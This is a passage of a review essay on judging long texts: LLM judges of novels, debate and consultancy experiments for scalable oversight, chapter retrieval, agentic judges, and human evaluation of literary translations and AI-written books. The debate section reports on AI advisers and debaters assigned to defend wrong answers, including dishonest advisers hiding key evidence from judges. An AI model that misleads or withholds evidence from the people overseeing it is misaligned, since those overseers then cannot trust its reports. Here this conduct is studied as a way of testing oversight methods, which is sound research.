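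Chapter averaging didn't work very well on the published novels in LongStoryEval, and a publisher shouldn't expect it to work as well on model-written manuscripts. Averaging is probably safer for published novels because their authors and editors have usually dealt with a collapsing final quarter before anyone on Goodreads sees it.

### Newer judges

Yang and Jin deliberately used old models. The training data for all six ended in 2023, so none could have been trained on reviews of novels from 2024. This made the test fair, but the correlations are weak evidence of what Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

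The closest thing to a replication comes from Yang, Wang and Jin (2026), in *ChangJuan*. They collected 300 Chinese novels, averaging 292,000 tokens, with ratings from the review site Douban, and tested judges on 90 recent ones. The correlations were much higher:

| Judge, using summaries | ChangJuan | LongStoryEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.456 | – |
| DeepSeek-Chat / DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.417 | 0.144 |
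| GPT-4o | 0.401 | 0.134 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.183 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.104 | 0.124 |

GPT-5 ordered about 73% of the pairs correctly if there were no ties. GPT-4o's correlation tripled, so newer models can't be the whole explanation.

Better summaries are one likely reason. The earlier study used incremental updating, which lost important details and produced summaries of very different lengths. In ChangJuan, a model summarizes each section of up to about 8,000 tokens in detail, then compresses these summaries into one of about 4,000 tokens. The judge also gets extracts from the beginning, middle and end of the book, and is told to weigh the aspects according to genre. When Yang and colleagues went back to the old kind of summary, the results got worse.

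But Llama 3.1-8B did no better than before, even with the improved summaries. It may be weak in Chinese, or the Chinese ratings may be easier to predict for models with knowledge of Chinese culture. The study changed the books, the readers and the method at once, so it can't separate these explanations.

The new summaries matched or beat chapter averaging, so there is little reason left to use the latter. Training also looked less impressive than it had with NovelCritique. Yang and colleagues trained a small judge called CLEM, this time on opinions that several readers shared instead of individual reviews. Training raised its correlation from 0.248 to 0.341, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5 all did better without special training.

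GPT-5 was released in August 2025, but Yang and colleagues compared summaries only with chapter averaging. The evidence on whole-document scoring therefore still comes from two 2024 models, although this method has probably gained the most from newer ones.

Repeating the four-way comparison with current models will require new books. A model from 2026 was almost certainly trained on text about *James*, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 2025. Yang and Jin have prepared a version of their test set with changed names and places, but it contains only summaries, because copyright prevents them from sharing the novels.

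## Judging a text from passages chosen by search or by debaters

A judge can also read only the passages of a book that bear on a particular question. Two sentences from a 90,000-word novel may be enough to show whether a one-handed lighthouse keeper ever uses both hands. But someone has to find those sentences, and a judge who hasn't read the book can't tell whether a third sentence would explain them.

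Researchers have mostly tested this strategy on answering questions about a story rather than judging its quality. Either debaters or a search program chose the passages.

### How a debate about a hidden story works

The debates come from research into how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers imitate that gap by showing a story to the debaters but not to the judge.

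The questions usually come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading questions, many of them about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The later experiments used questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that everyone answered correctly with unlimited time. The judge chooses between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one:

1. Each debater reads the story and has to defend one of the two answers, so one debater is always arguing for the wrong one.
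2. The debaters write short arguments and support them with quotations.
3. A program checks whether each quotation appears word for word in the story, and marks it as verified if it does.
4. After a few rounds, the judge picks an answer.

Without a check on quotations, a debater could invent a scene. A verified quotation can still mislead if the next sentence reverses its meaning, but then the opponent has a good reason to quote that sentence.

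The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser who has read the story defends one answer. That answer is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions, but nobody contradicts the adviser.

### Results from 2022 to 2024

In the first experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. The workers saw the story alone, with quotations that writers had chosen for each answer, or with both quotations and arguments. They did best with quotations but no arguments.

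The writers had worked independently, so neither side replied to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges five minutes per judgment, but the arguments still didn't help the judges answer the questions.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges entirely. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team, and the judges could question them and decide when to stop. With this setup, debate did clearly better than a single adviser. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when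 it defended the correct one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved model debates by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive one. Both human and model judges then did much better with debate than with a single adviser.

| Experiment | Time with the story | No help | Quotations only | Single adviser | Both sides argue |
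|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | 68% | 73% | – | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 5 minutes | – | 75% | – | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | – | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | None | – | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | None | 60% | – | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | None | 48% | – | 54% | 76% |

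The first row covers about half of that experiment's questions. The three conditions came out in the same order for the other half.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater, four judge models, and two more collections of questions about hidden texts. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. All but the weakest judge were also more accurate with debate than with no help. But every judge was most accurate when given the text. Khan and colleagues found the same with GPT-4-Turbo, which was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story.

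### Do the arguments help, or only the quotations?

The early and later experiments made different comparisons, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations and some time with the story. The later experiments tested whether a debate, including its quotations, helps a judge who has never seen the story and could otherwise do little better than guess.

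Quotations helped in both cases. When Khan and colleagues removed the arguments and left only the quotations, their model judge became more accurate, because the arguments had mostly helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Removing only the quotations made it less accurate. Khan and colleagues didn't test human judges this way, but 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they had relied mostly on the quotations. Extra rounds of argument didn't make model judges more accurate in this experiment or in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

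The judges in the later experiments also had more training, and their questions were harder to answer from a quick look at the story. These differences may explain part of the gap, but the quotations seem to matter most.

An opponent is still useful for deciding which quotations the judge sees. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a single human adviser showed the judge 5.8% of the story on average and a pair of debaters showed only 3.5%, yet the judges of debates were more accurate. Among the wrong verdicts with a single adviser, 52% involved a dishonest adviser who kept the key evidence from the judge, and the share was 74% in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it.

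Two advisers who never see each other's arguments may help a judge nearly as much as a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported judge accuracy of 68% with one adviser, 77% with debate, and close to 77% with two separate advisers. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other properly or the judge gained nothing from the refutations.

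The single adviser is also an unusually weak baseline, because it has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues considered only the cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself, it was right on about 88% of the hidden-text questions, and judges were more accurate with an adviser than with the equivalent debate. But judges mostly followed the adviser when it was wrong, and debate made them much better at noticing the error. An opponent is therefore most useful when the adviser is unreliable or has something to gain from a particular verdict.

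Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, attribute part of the earlier gains from debate to finding evidence, and tested debate on programming and logic problems where nothing was hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution, a second criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, and almost all the benefit came from its first statement, which suggests that an opponent doesn't need to say much. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked the solution much less often when it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

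### Could debaters settle whether a novel is good?

At 240 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes 21 minutes to read, while the debates that Michael and colleagues collected were about 1,000 words long and take four minutes. Debate would save far more time with a novel. If debaters again quoted 3.5% of the text, a judge would read 3,150 words of a 90,000-word novel, which takes 13 minutes.

But QuALITY questions have one right answer, which a particular passage often reveals, whereas no single passage can settle whether a novel deserves four stars or two. Suppose two novels each contain 360 passages of 250 words, of which 18 are badly written in the first novel and 180 in the second. In a debate about each novel, one debater accurately quotes six of the worst passages and the other accurately quotes six of the best. The two debates may look the same to the judge, although the second novel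 has ten times as many badly written passages. Passages chosen at random would reveal the difference.

Even questions with a right answer can be hard to settle with quotations. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong. In 26% of them, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Both problems would surely be more common in debates about pacing or character development.

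Debate seems better suited to specific accusations. Suppose one debater claims that the lighthouse keeper uses a hand he no longer has, and quotes the amputation and the later passage where he grips a railing with that hand. The other debater can search the 34 chapters between those passages for an artificial hand. This could reduce the false alarms that contradiction checkers raise when they compare two passages without the events between them.

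A claim that something is missing from the text is harder to check from quotations. In the two-round experiment by Parrish and colleagues, one question asked about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human passengers. The correct answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically make such demands. The other writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is a very good objection, but no quotation can prove it. The judges could look at the story, but with only the quotations they would have had to take the writer's word for it.

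A debate at least gives the other side a chance to disprove such a claim. If one debater says a novel never explains how the drowned sister can telephone in chapter 31, the other needs only one passage to refute it. If the other debater doesn't produce one, the judge has some reason to believe the claim. But debaters often miss good evidence. In the debates Khan and colleagues examined, the most common problem was that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, which happened in 67% of the wrong verdicts.

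### Finding the right chapters

A search program doesn't select passages to support one side, but it can also miss the passage that matters. *Narrative World Model* tested the effect of such omissions using 176 questions about five serialised novels of 50 chapters each. Every question required evidence from at least two chapters. One question was how a governess's role changes between chapter 3, where she torments the heroine, and chapter 9, where she begs the heroine for help.

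The system it introduces takes notes on each chapter, including who knows what, where objects are, how relationships have changed and which plot threads are still open. Each note records its chapter and the supporting passage. When a question arrives, the system ranks the notes by wording and meaning, adds others that are directly linked to the best matches, and passes on a selection of up to about 3,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions from this selection and from several other inputs:

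| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Correct answers out of 176 |
|---|---|
| The right chapters | 176 (100%) |
| Notes selected for the question | 158 (89.8%) |
| Every chapter so far | 150 (85.2%) |
| Facts selected by Graphiti, a general-purpose memory system | 101 (57.4%) |
| The same notes in chapter order, cut off at the length limit | 63 (35.8%) |
| Passages found by an ordinary search | 31 (17.6%) |

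Opus 4.8 got 18 questions wrong when it was given the selected notes. It answered all 18 correctly when it was given the right chapters, so the mistakes came from the selection rather than from its reading.

Opus 4.8 got 26 questions wrong even when it was given every chapter so far, which always included the necessary evidence. A model with a large context window therefore still has to search the text, but it does so internally, where nobody can see which passages it overlooked. The full text did no better than a good selection, but it wasn't clearly worse, because the difference between 150 and 158 could easily be chance.

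Judges in the debate experiments, by contrast, always did best with the full text. Length probably explains the difference. A QuALITY story has only a few thousand tokens, so judges can easily find the relevant passages as they read, and replacing the story with selected passages can only remove information.

The perfect score with the right chapters is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.5 wrote the questions, and Opus 4.8 helped filter them by checking the answers against the cited passages. Questions that Opus 4.8 misunderstood even with the evidence may therefore have been excluded. The automatic scoring was also lenient, since an answer could pass with half of the important words in the expected answer.

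The test also put the ordinary search at a disadvantage by excluding any question that could be answered from the single best-matching passage. The system did less well on 576 questions about 12 out-of-copyright books, where the selected notes led to 62.5% correct answers and the ordinary search to 31.4%. Pocket FM, the company that developed the system, ran the main test on its own unpublished collection, so outsiders can't repeat it.

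The results still suggest a way to check a suspected fault in a long novel. A model could read the whole book and name the relevant chapters, then judge whether the fault is real in a new prompt containing only those chapters. This wouldn't help if the model named the wrong chapters, but an editor could see which ones it had used.

### Judges that plan their own searches

In all these experiments, the judge starts with a question from somebody else. A judge model can also decide for itself what to check. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe judges that gather evidence before giving a verdict. An agentic judge, as they call it, works in a loop:

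1. It chooses a check, based on the text and what it has found so far.
2. It carries out the check, for example by searching a document or running a program.
3. It adds the result to its notes.
4. It chooses another check or gives its verdict.

Suppose such a judge reads in chapter 31 that the sister has telephoned. It searches for her name, finds the drowning in chapter 3, and then looks for any hint that she survived. If it finds none, it marks down the plot and cites both chapters.

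You et al. also include judges that follow a fixed list of checks. This would cover the judge in *RubricAtlas*, which had to find relevant passages before answering yes-or-no questions about a financial report. They exclude systems that only ask several copies of a model for an overall score under different job titles, because none of the copies checks anything new.

These judges can divide the work among several models, use outside tools, keep notes and plan their checks. One system described in the survey rewrites mathematical reasoning as formal statements and verifies them step by step. Others inspect files or run code to check whether an AI system did what it reported. These judges are mainly built for cases where the evidence lies outside the text, such as a medical report citing a dosage that may be out of date. The evidence for a contradiction in a novel is all in the text, so the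 judge's problem is finding it.

It is not yet clear how much the extra work helps. You et al. compared five agentic judges on three collections of test cases and found uneven gains. These collections mostly test whether a judge prefers the better of several responses, and an ordinary judge can often do that without looking anything up. You et al. therefore call for tests of whether a judge can find the evidence it needs.

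None of the studies discussed here tested whether such a judge agrees with people who have read the whole book, which is the important test for long prose. A fair comparison would give the same model the same novels, once with the full text in a single prompt and once with a search tool, and compare both sets of scores with readers' ratings.

### Faults that nobody thinks to look for

A judge has to suspect a fault before searching for it. If Anna dies in chapter 3 and chapter 31 says only that "Anna rang about the boat", a judge who hasn't read chapter 3 has no reason to look up whether she is alive. Debaters have the same problem, since they can only argue about faults that one of them has noticed.

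One remedy is to check every fact, whether or not it looks suspicious. Deng and colleagues' trees of facts contained about 1,400 facts per novel. Searching for evidence against each one, with 3,000 tokens of results per search, would take 4.2 million tokens and cost about $34 at $8 per million, enough to pay for 35 complete readings of the 90,000-word novel. A checklist limited to, for instance, deaths, injuries, birth dates and the whereabouts of important objects would cost less. It would catch Anna's telephone call but miss a detective who forgets what a witness told him.

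Missing material is even harder to find, because a search for a scene that was never written returns only scenes that resemble it. The notes in *Narrative World Model* are a partial solution because they record which plot threads are open and which are resolved. Any thread still open after the last chapter is a possible loose end, and the note gives the judge a passage to start from. The system was tested on questions about stories, not on finding loose ends. Like summaries of earlier chapters, the notes would help only if they recorded the thread when it first appeared.

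## Human readers judging whole excerpts, short sections and sampled passages

People comparing two translations can read single sentences, short sections or whole documents. How much they read at a time can change which translation they prefer, as it did in a 2018 dispute over whether machines had caught up with professional translators.

### Sentences or articles: the parity dispute of 2018

Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English at "human parity", meaning that they found no statistically significant difference between its scores and those of professional translations. Their raters were bilingual crowd workers, who scored one sentence at a time.

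Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators to compare the same translations. Four saw the Chinese source and chose the version that expressed its meaning better. Another four saw only the English and chose the better English. Both groups could declare ties. All eight translators judged both single sentences in random order and complete articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

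| Question and unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Raters who judged meaning chose the machine translation slightly more often when they saw single sentences, though the gap could easily be chance. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human translation, and the difference was statistically significant. Raters who judged only the English preferred the human translation in both cases. For them, the main effect of seeing whole articles was to turn some votes for the machine into ties.

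The switch from single sentences to articles is the most likely cause of the new result. Läubli and colleagues had also replaced the crowd workers with professionals and the scores with a direct comparison, and either change might have affected the result. But when the professionals judged sentence by sentence, they were no better than the crowd workers at telling the two versions apart.

For example, in a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only the sentence containing "WeChat Move" can't know that the app had a different name two sentences earlier. Läubli and colleagues also expected raters reading whole articles to catch mistranslations of ambiguous words, and they noticed that the human translators had chosen better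 linking words between sentences.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 200 judgments of meaning come from the same four people rating only 50 articles, and one of the four slightly preferred the machine. Two raters gave the same answer about half the time, whether judging sentences or articles.

This result is now out of date as a measure of translation quality. The 2018 system translated each sentence without access to the sentences around it, so it could keep a name consistent only by chance, while current models can process a whole book. The point about method still holds, although an eight-sentence article is very short compared with a translated novel, which at 6,000 sentences is more than 700 times as long.

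Giving raters the full document isn't enough if they score it in pieces. The translators in the Korean experiment scored this way and failed to mark down the patched-together documents, whereas the raters in 2018 gave one verdict per article.

### Thirty pages at once, then 300 words at a time

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer excerpts. It compares published English translations with machine translations of the openings of 15 recent novels, five each from French, Polish and Japanese. The openings averaged about 7,600 words, or some 30 printed pages. The novels include Olga Tokarczuk's *The Empusium* and Andrzej Sapkowski's *The Witcher: Crossroads of Ravens*.

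Two AI agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produced the machine translations. The agents wrote a style guide for each book, translated it in chunks of about 1,000 tokens, reviewed and revised each chunk, and then checked the full draft for inconsistencies. This process has a fair chance of catching inconsistencies such as an app being given three different names.

Fifteen keen readers, who reported reading between 12 and 120 books a year, each judged two of the openings:

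1. The reader read one version from start to finish, without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated it, and rated it.
2. The reader did the same with the other version.
3. The reader chose the version they would rather continue reading and explained why.
4. After a break of at least a day, the reader went through the opening again in sections of about 300 words, with the two versions side by side. For each section, the reader highlighted good and poor phrases, chose a version and gave a reason.

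Two readers read each of the 15 openings, which makes 30 comparisons of whole openings. The openings contained 386 sections in total, so there were 772 comparisons of sections.

| | Whole openings | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 30 | 772 |
| Chose the human translation | 19 (63%) | 522 (68%) |
| Chose the machine translation | 11 (37%) | 250 (32%) |
| Both readers made the same choice | 6 of 15 (40%) | 246 of 386 (63.7%) |

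Readers preferred the human translation at almost the same rate for whole openings (63%) as for sections (68%). Ferstler and colleagues describe the preference as clearer in the sections, and only that result is statistically significant. With only 30 choices between whole openings, the true share there could be anywhere from 44% to 80%. If readers preferred the human version 68% of the time at both lengths, it should win about 20 of those 30 choices, and it won 19. The same 63% would have been significant with about 70 independent comparisons.

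The 772 choices also carry much less information than 772 independent opinions would, because each reader made about 26 of them on the same book, and somebody who dislikes a translator's style will probably dislike it on every page. Ferstler and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis. Their estimate of the human translation's share for a typical reader and book, converted from odds, ranges from 59% to 88%, nearly as wide as the range for whole openings. Cutting 15 books into 386 pieces gives more detail about those books but doesn't add books or readers.

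### How far two readers agree

The two readers of each book preferred the same translation of the whole opening for only six of the 15 books. Both chose the human translation for five books and the machine translation for one. If every reader had independently picked the human translation 63% of the time, the two readers would have agreed on about eight books. The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no evidence here that readers share a view of which translation is better.

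Agreement on sections was higher, at 63.7%, but by the same calculation chance alone would produce 56%. Readers had to choose even when they saw little difference, and in about 31% of the comparisons they said the two versions were of similar quality. Leaving out every section that either reader described this way raises agreement to 72.2%. When each reader thought one version or the other was significantly better, they agreed on 79.5%. Chance would give about 61% in both cases. Readers therefore recognise some of the same faults, mainly the obvious ones.

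Agreement also varied widely between books. For Masateru Konishi's *My Grandfather, the Master Detective*, the readers made the same choice in 21 of 22 sections. For the *Witcher* novel, they agreed on only six of 23, fewer than expected if both had chosen at random.

Reading order could explain part of the disagreement. One reader of each book started with the human translation and the other with the machine translation, so two readers who both preferred whichever version they read second would disagree. Ferstler and colleagues found no effect of order, but with only 30 choices they could have detected only a large one.

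Readers' guesses about the translator may also have affected their preferences. They correctly identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 comparisons, close to the 15 expected by chance, yet in 28 they believed that the version they preferred was the human one. Either they assumed that the better text must be human, or they marked a text down once they suspected a machine. One reader mistook a human translation for a machine's because of its dashes but still preferred it.

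### What readers notice at each length

Ferstler and colleagues sorted the readers' explanations into categories. The table shows the most common reasons for choosing a version:

| Version chosen | Reasons, whole openings | Reasons, sections |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Smoothness (15 of 19), ease of following (8), natural wording (6), sentence structure (6) | Smoothness (92 of 522), clear wording (87), natural wording (80), ease of following (64) |
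| Machine | Enjoyment, smoothness and engagement (5 of 11 each), rich wording (4) | Natural wording (35 of 250), suitable register (29), smoothness (26), rich wording (23) |

After reading a 30-page opening, people mostly described what reading the book had been like, while after a 300-word section they talked more about the wording. The difference is clearest in their reasons for choosing the machine translation. Enjoyment and engagement were the top reasons for openings but weren't among the top four for sections.

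The percentages in the two columns aren't directly comparable. Comments on whole openings were longer, so they had room for more reasons. The researchers also categorised those comments by hand, while GPT-5.4 categorised most of the comments on sections.

The readers' comments show the same contrast. One reader preferred the machine's version of Haruo Yuki's *The Ark* because the human translation was boring and "I felt my mind wandering", a reaction that takes more than 300 words to develop. In a section of another Japanese novel, a reader preferred the machine's "bento containers" to the human translator's "plastic containers" because it suited the setting and didn't sound cheap. A word choice like that is a good reason to prefer one version of a section, but it would be an odd reason to prefer one version of a whole novel.

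The procedure encouraged this attention to words, because readers had to highlight good and poor phrases before they chose. In 91.5% of the sections without a tie, readers preferred the version with the better balance of good and poor words. They may have chosen because of those phrases, or formed a preference first and then highlighted the phrases that supported it.

### The reader whose preference reversed

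In a small side study, five readers compared translations from Japanese or Polish into French, Spanish, Polish and Japanese. The French reader, who wasn't among the 15, preferred the machine translation after reading both versions in full, rating it 5 out of 5 on questions such as acceptability and smoothness and the human version 4. But in the second stage, the same reader preferred the human translation in 17 of 22 sections.

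The other four readers preferred the human translation both times. Together, the five readers preferred it in 103 of 111 sections, a much wider margin than in English. Because there were only five readers, some of them researchers or volunteers, this is only weak evidence that machines translate less well into other languages.

The French reader may well have missed the machine's faults at full length and found them in the sections, but the experiment can't show this, because the two stages differed in more than length. The reader always judged the sections second, after reading the whole opening twice. The reader also saw the two versions of a section side by side, but at full length had finished one version before starting the other.

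Readers in the main study found it easier to identify the machine translation when they saw the versions side by side. One had misidentified it for both books, realised this only when comparing sections, and said that reading the versions separately had made "a huge, huge difference". Another found the machine translation quite easy to spot side by side, but thought that on its own it resembled the work of a human amateur.

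Separating these causes would take two more groups of readers. One would compare sections without having read the opening, and the other would read whole openings in parallel columns. If the second group made the same choices as the readers who judged sections, the layout would matter more than the length. This would be expensive, since Ferstler and colleagues paid each reader $110 per book for about four hours of work.

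### Why winning most sections may not win the book

Even without these complications, a translation can win most of the sections and lose overall. Suppose an opening has 26 sections, and a reader scores both translations of each from 0 to 10. Translation A is slightly crisper in 18 sections and leads by one point in each. In the other eight, which contain most of the dialogue, A makes it hard to tell who is speaking, so B leads by four points in each.

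| | Sections won | Total lead in those sections |
|---|---|---|
| Translation A | 18 (69%) | 18 × 1 = 18 points |
| Translation B | 8 (31%) | 8 × 4 = 32 points |

A wins 69% of the sections, about the same share as the human translations won, but B is 14 points ahead overall. Asking readers how strongly they prefer one version of each section solves this problem. Ferstler and colleagues did this and found that the human translations still came out ahead after accounting for strength of preference.

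Scores for separate sections can also miss damage that spreads. If version A confuses two speakers in section 5, somebody reading only A may misunderstand the next ten sections. Somebody comparing the versions side by side can clear up the confusion by reading section 5 in version B, so A's later sections seem fine. One of the readers said of the machine's version that, without the human version next to it, "I would not have known that first line was a quote."

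Readers who judge sections separately may also miss names that are inconsistent between sections, or a style that becomes tiresome over many pages. A translator who splits every long sentence in two, for example, may make each section easier to read but 30 pages monotonous.

Pooling sections from several books can also mislead, because a translation can win most of the sections but lose most of the books. Suppose there are three books of 26 sections each, and the human translation wins all 26 sections of the first but only 12 in each of the other two. It has won 50 of 78 sections, or 64%, but lost two of the three books. The real data also varied widely between books. Readers chose the machine's version in 4% to 88% of a book's sections, with the highest share for Asako Yuzuki's *Hooked*, where both readers consistently preferred it. An overall figure of 68% is therefore a poor guide to which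 translation of a particular novel to buy.

Section comparisons are still useful for showing where a translation goes wrong. Readers marked 101 words per 1,000 as poor in the machine translations and 43 in the human ones. The machine translations were also less even in quality, with poor wording making up at least a tenth of the text in 41.7% of their sections, compared with 11.9% of the human translators' sections. An editor could send the marked sections back for revision, whereas a vote on the whole opening wouldn't show which sections to revise.

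### Can an excerpt stand in for a book?

The "whole" openings are also samples, since 8,000 words is about 9% of a 90,000-word novel. Ferstler and colleagues used openings because of copyright and cost, and they acknowledge that pacing and narrative voice may change later in a book.

A book's opening can mislead readers about its quality. In the first 30 pages of *Hooked*, the heroine seemed to one reader far too odd for a successful businesswoman, and the reader blamed the translation. After looking the book up, the reader learned that the heroine is a stalker on the verge of giving in to her obsession, so she was supposed to seem odd.

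Other researchers use much shorter excerpts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), trained writers and general readers compared passages of up to 450 words by people and by AI, without knowing which was which. The paper defends this length by arguing that a short excerpt isolates the voice, style and quality that a writer must sustain in any longer work. It adds that good excerpts are meaningful building blocks, since people also write novels piece by piece, and that a person could steer a model to produce a book from them.

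This argument is reasonable for prose, since a writer who can't manage 450 good words won't manage 90,000. But 450 words are only half a percent of the novel, and inferring from them that the rest is good means assuming the writer can keep it up. An excerpt also can't show whether the novel's parts fit together.

### Rating five passages from a book

Taking several passages from different parts of a book is an obvious improvement. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Wrote the Book?* to check a collection of AI-written books they had made for testing programs that identify which model wrote a text. Ten volunteers evaluated ten books, each written by a different model. For each book, they rated five randomly chosen passages on five qualities, using a scale of 1 to 5, then answered five questions about the whole book.

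*MULTIGHOSTBENCH* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with fiction that Google's Gemini Pro had written in six languages. Two volunteers rated each book.

| Quality | Shetty and colleagues | Greco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages: follows the outline | 4.2 | 4.66 |
| Passages: fluency | 4.3 | 4.15 |
| Passages: varied language | 4.4 | 4.18 |
| Passages: coherence | 4.3 | 4.45 |
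| Passages: engagement | 3.6 | 3.73 |
| Book: coherence | 3.8 | 4.16 |
| Book: engagement | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Book: characters' emotions | 3.8 | 3.83 |
| Book: complexity | 3.3 | 3.41 |
| Book: surprising ending | 3.4 | 3.16 |

In both studies, the volunteers rated the books lower than their passages for coherence and engagement, the two qualities they rated for both. This could be because the models wrote good passages that didn't form a good book. But a reader who has seen only five separate passages might find even a coherent book hard to follow.

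The question about the ending is even harder to answer this way, because five random passages will usually miss it. Shetty and colleagues also removed the first and last 1,500 tokens of every book in their collection, so that titles and similar clues wouldn't reveal the author. If the volunteers' passages came from these trimmed versions, none could have included the real ending.

Agreement between the volunteers was poor. Shetty and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They attribute this to the subjective questions and the length of the books, which average 49,000 words and may be hard to follow. Greco and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.214, with large differences between languages.

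Both studies also report a more reassuring figure, the share of ratings within one point of each other, which was 70% in the first and 84.4% in the second. On a five-point scale, agreement this high can arise by chance. Suppose volunteers rated books at random without reading them, with a 20% chance of giving a 3 and a 40% chance each of giving a 4 or a 5. Two ratings would differ by more than one point only when one was a 3 and the other a 5, which would happen 16% of the time, so 84% would be within one point.

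Shetty and colleagues say they mainly wanted to confirm that the books were of reasonable quality, and the ratings are probably good enough for that. They can't be used to rank the ten models, because each model had only one book and a low score might reflect the book's genre or the volunteers who rated it. They also don't explain the one really bad result, Gemini Pro's Russian fiction, which got 4.9 for following the outline but 1.5 for engagement. With so few ratings, it's unclear whether the model usually writes dull Russian fiction or only did so in this book.

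### Judging half of a text

The best evidence that a random sample can replace a full evaluation comes from research on summaries. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to check with less work whether a summary is faithful to its source. Of 162 papers on long summaries, 73% had no human evaluation of those summaries.

They first compared two ways of scoring 120 summaries, half of science-fiction stories and half of biomedical articles. In one, three people each gave the whole summary a rating. In the other, three people marked each clause as faithful or unfaithful, and the score was the share of faithful clauses:

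score = faithful clauses / all clauses judged

Scoring by clause instead of by whole summary reduced the average standard deviation between raters from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles, with ratings converted to a 100-point scale. The two methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so scoring by clause seems to measure the same thing with less noise.

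As with the translated novels, people agreed more about small pieces than about the whole. This may be because small pieces are easier to judge, but raters are also answering a different question. Whether the story supports a clause is close to a matter of fact, while rating the faithfulness of a whole summary requires each rater to decide how much a wrong name matters compared with a wrong ending. Scoring by clause avoids that disagreement by counting every clause equally, which Krishna and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation.

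Next, they drew random subsets of their existing clause judgments to test how many clauses raters could skip. Scores based on half the clauses had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores. If there were no ties, the two sets of scores put 89% to 95% of the pairs of summaries in the same order. Disagreement also increased, with a standard deviation 30% to 40% higher. For the biomedical articles, clause judgments lost their advantage over whole-summary ratings when the subsets contained 30% of the clauses or fewer.

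The correlation is somewhat inflated because each half is part of the full set it is compared with. Giving each rater a different random half also helped, since three raters together then covered most of the summary. Researchers who sample chapters from a novel could also give each rater a different sample, with no extra work.

Krishna and colleagues warn that a partial check may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and one is false, so its true score is 95%. A rater who judges ten clauses will find the error half the time and give 90%, and will otherwise give 100%. The average over many summaries is still right, but the score for this one is always wrong. This hardly mattered in 2023, when systems made plenty of errors, but it matters more now that models make fewer.

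Two other differences make it risky to apply this result to novels. The summaries averaged only a little over 200 words, so half of one still leaves a fair amount of text to judge. More importantly, the raters skipped some of the summary's clauses but still had to read the source, and the stories averaged about 5,000 words. Krishna and colleagues highlighted the relevant sentences in the source to save the raters reading time, but the highlights barely changed accuracy (92% with them and 93% without) and didn't save time overall. Almost all the raters they questioned said they had to read the entire source first, partly to work out who "he" and "she" were.

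So the experiment supports making fewer judgments, but not reading less of the book. Someone who has read a whole novel can probably rate a random half of its chapters and get nearly the same average as from rating them all.

### The odds of reading the right chapters

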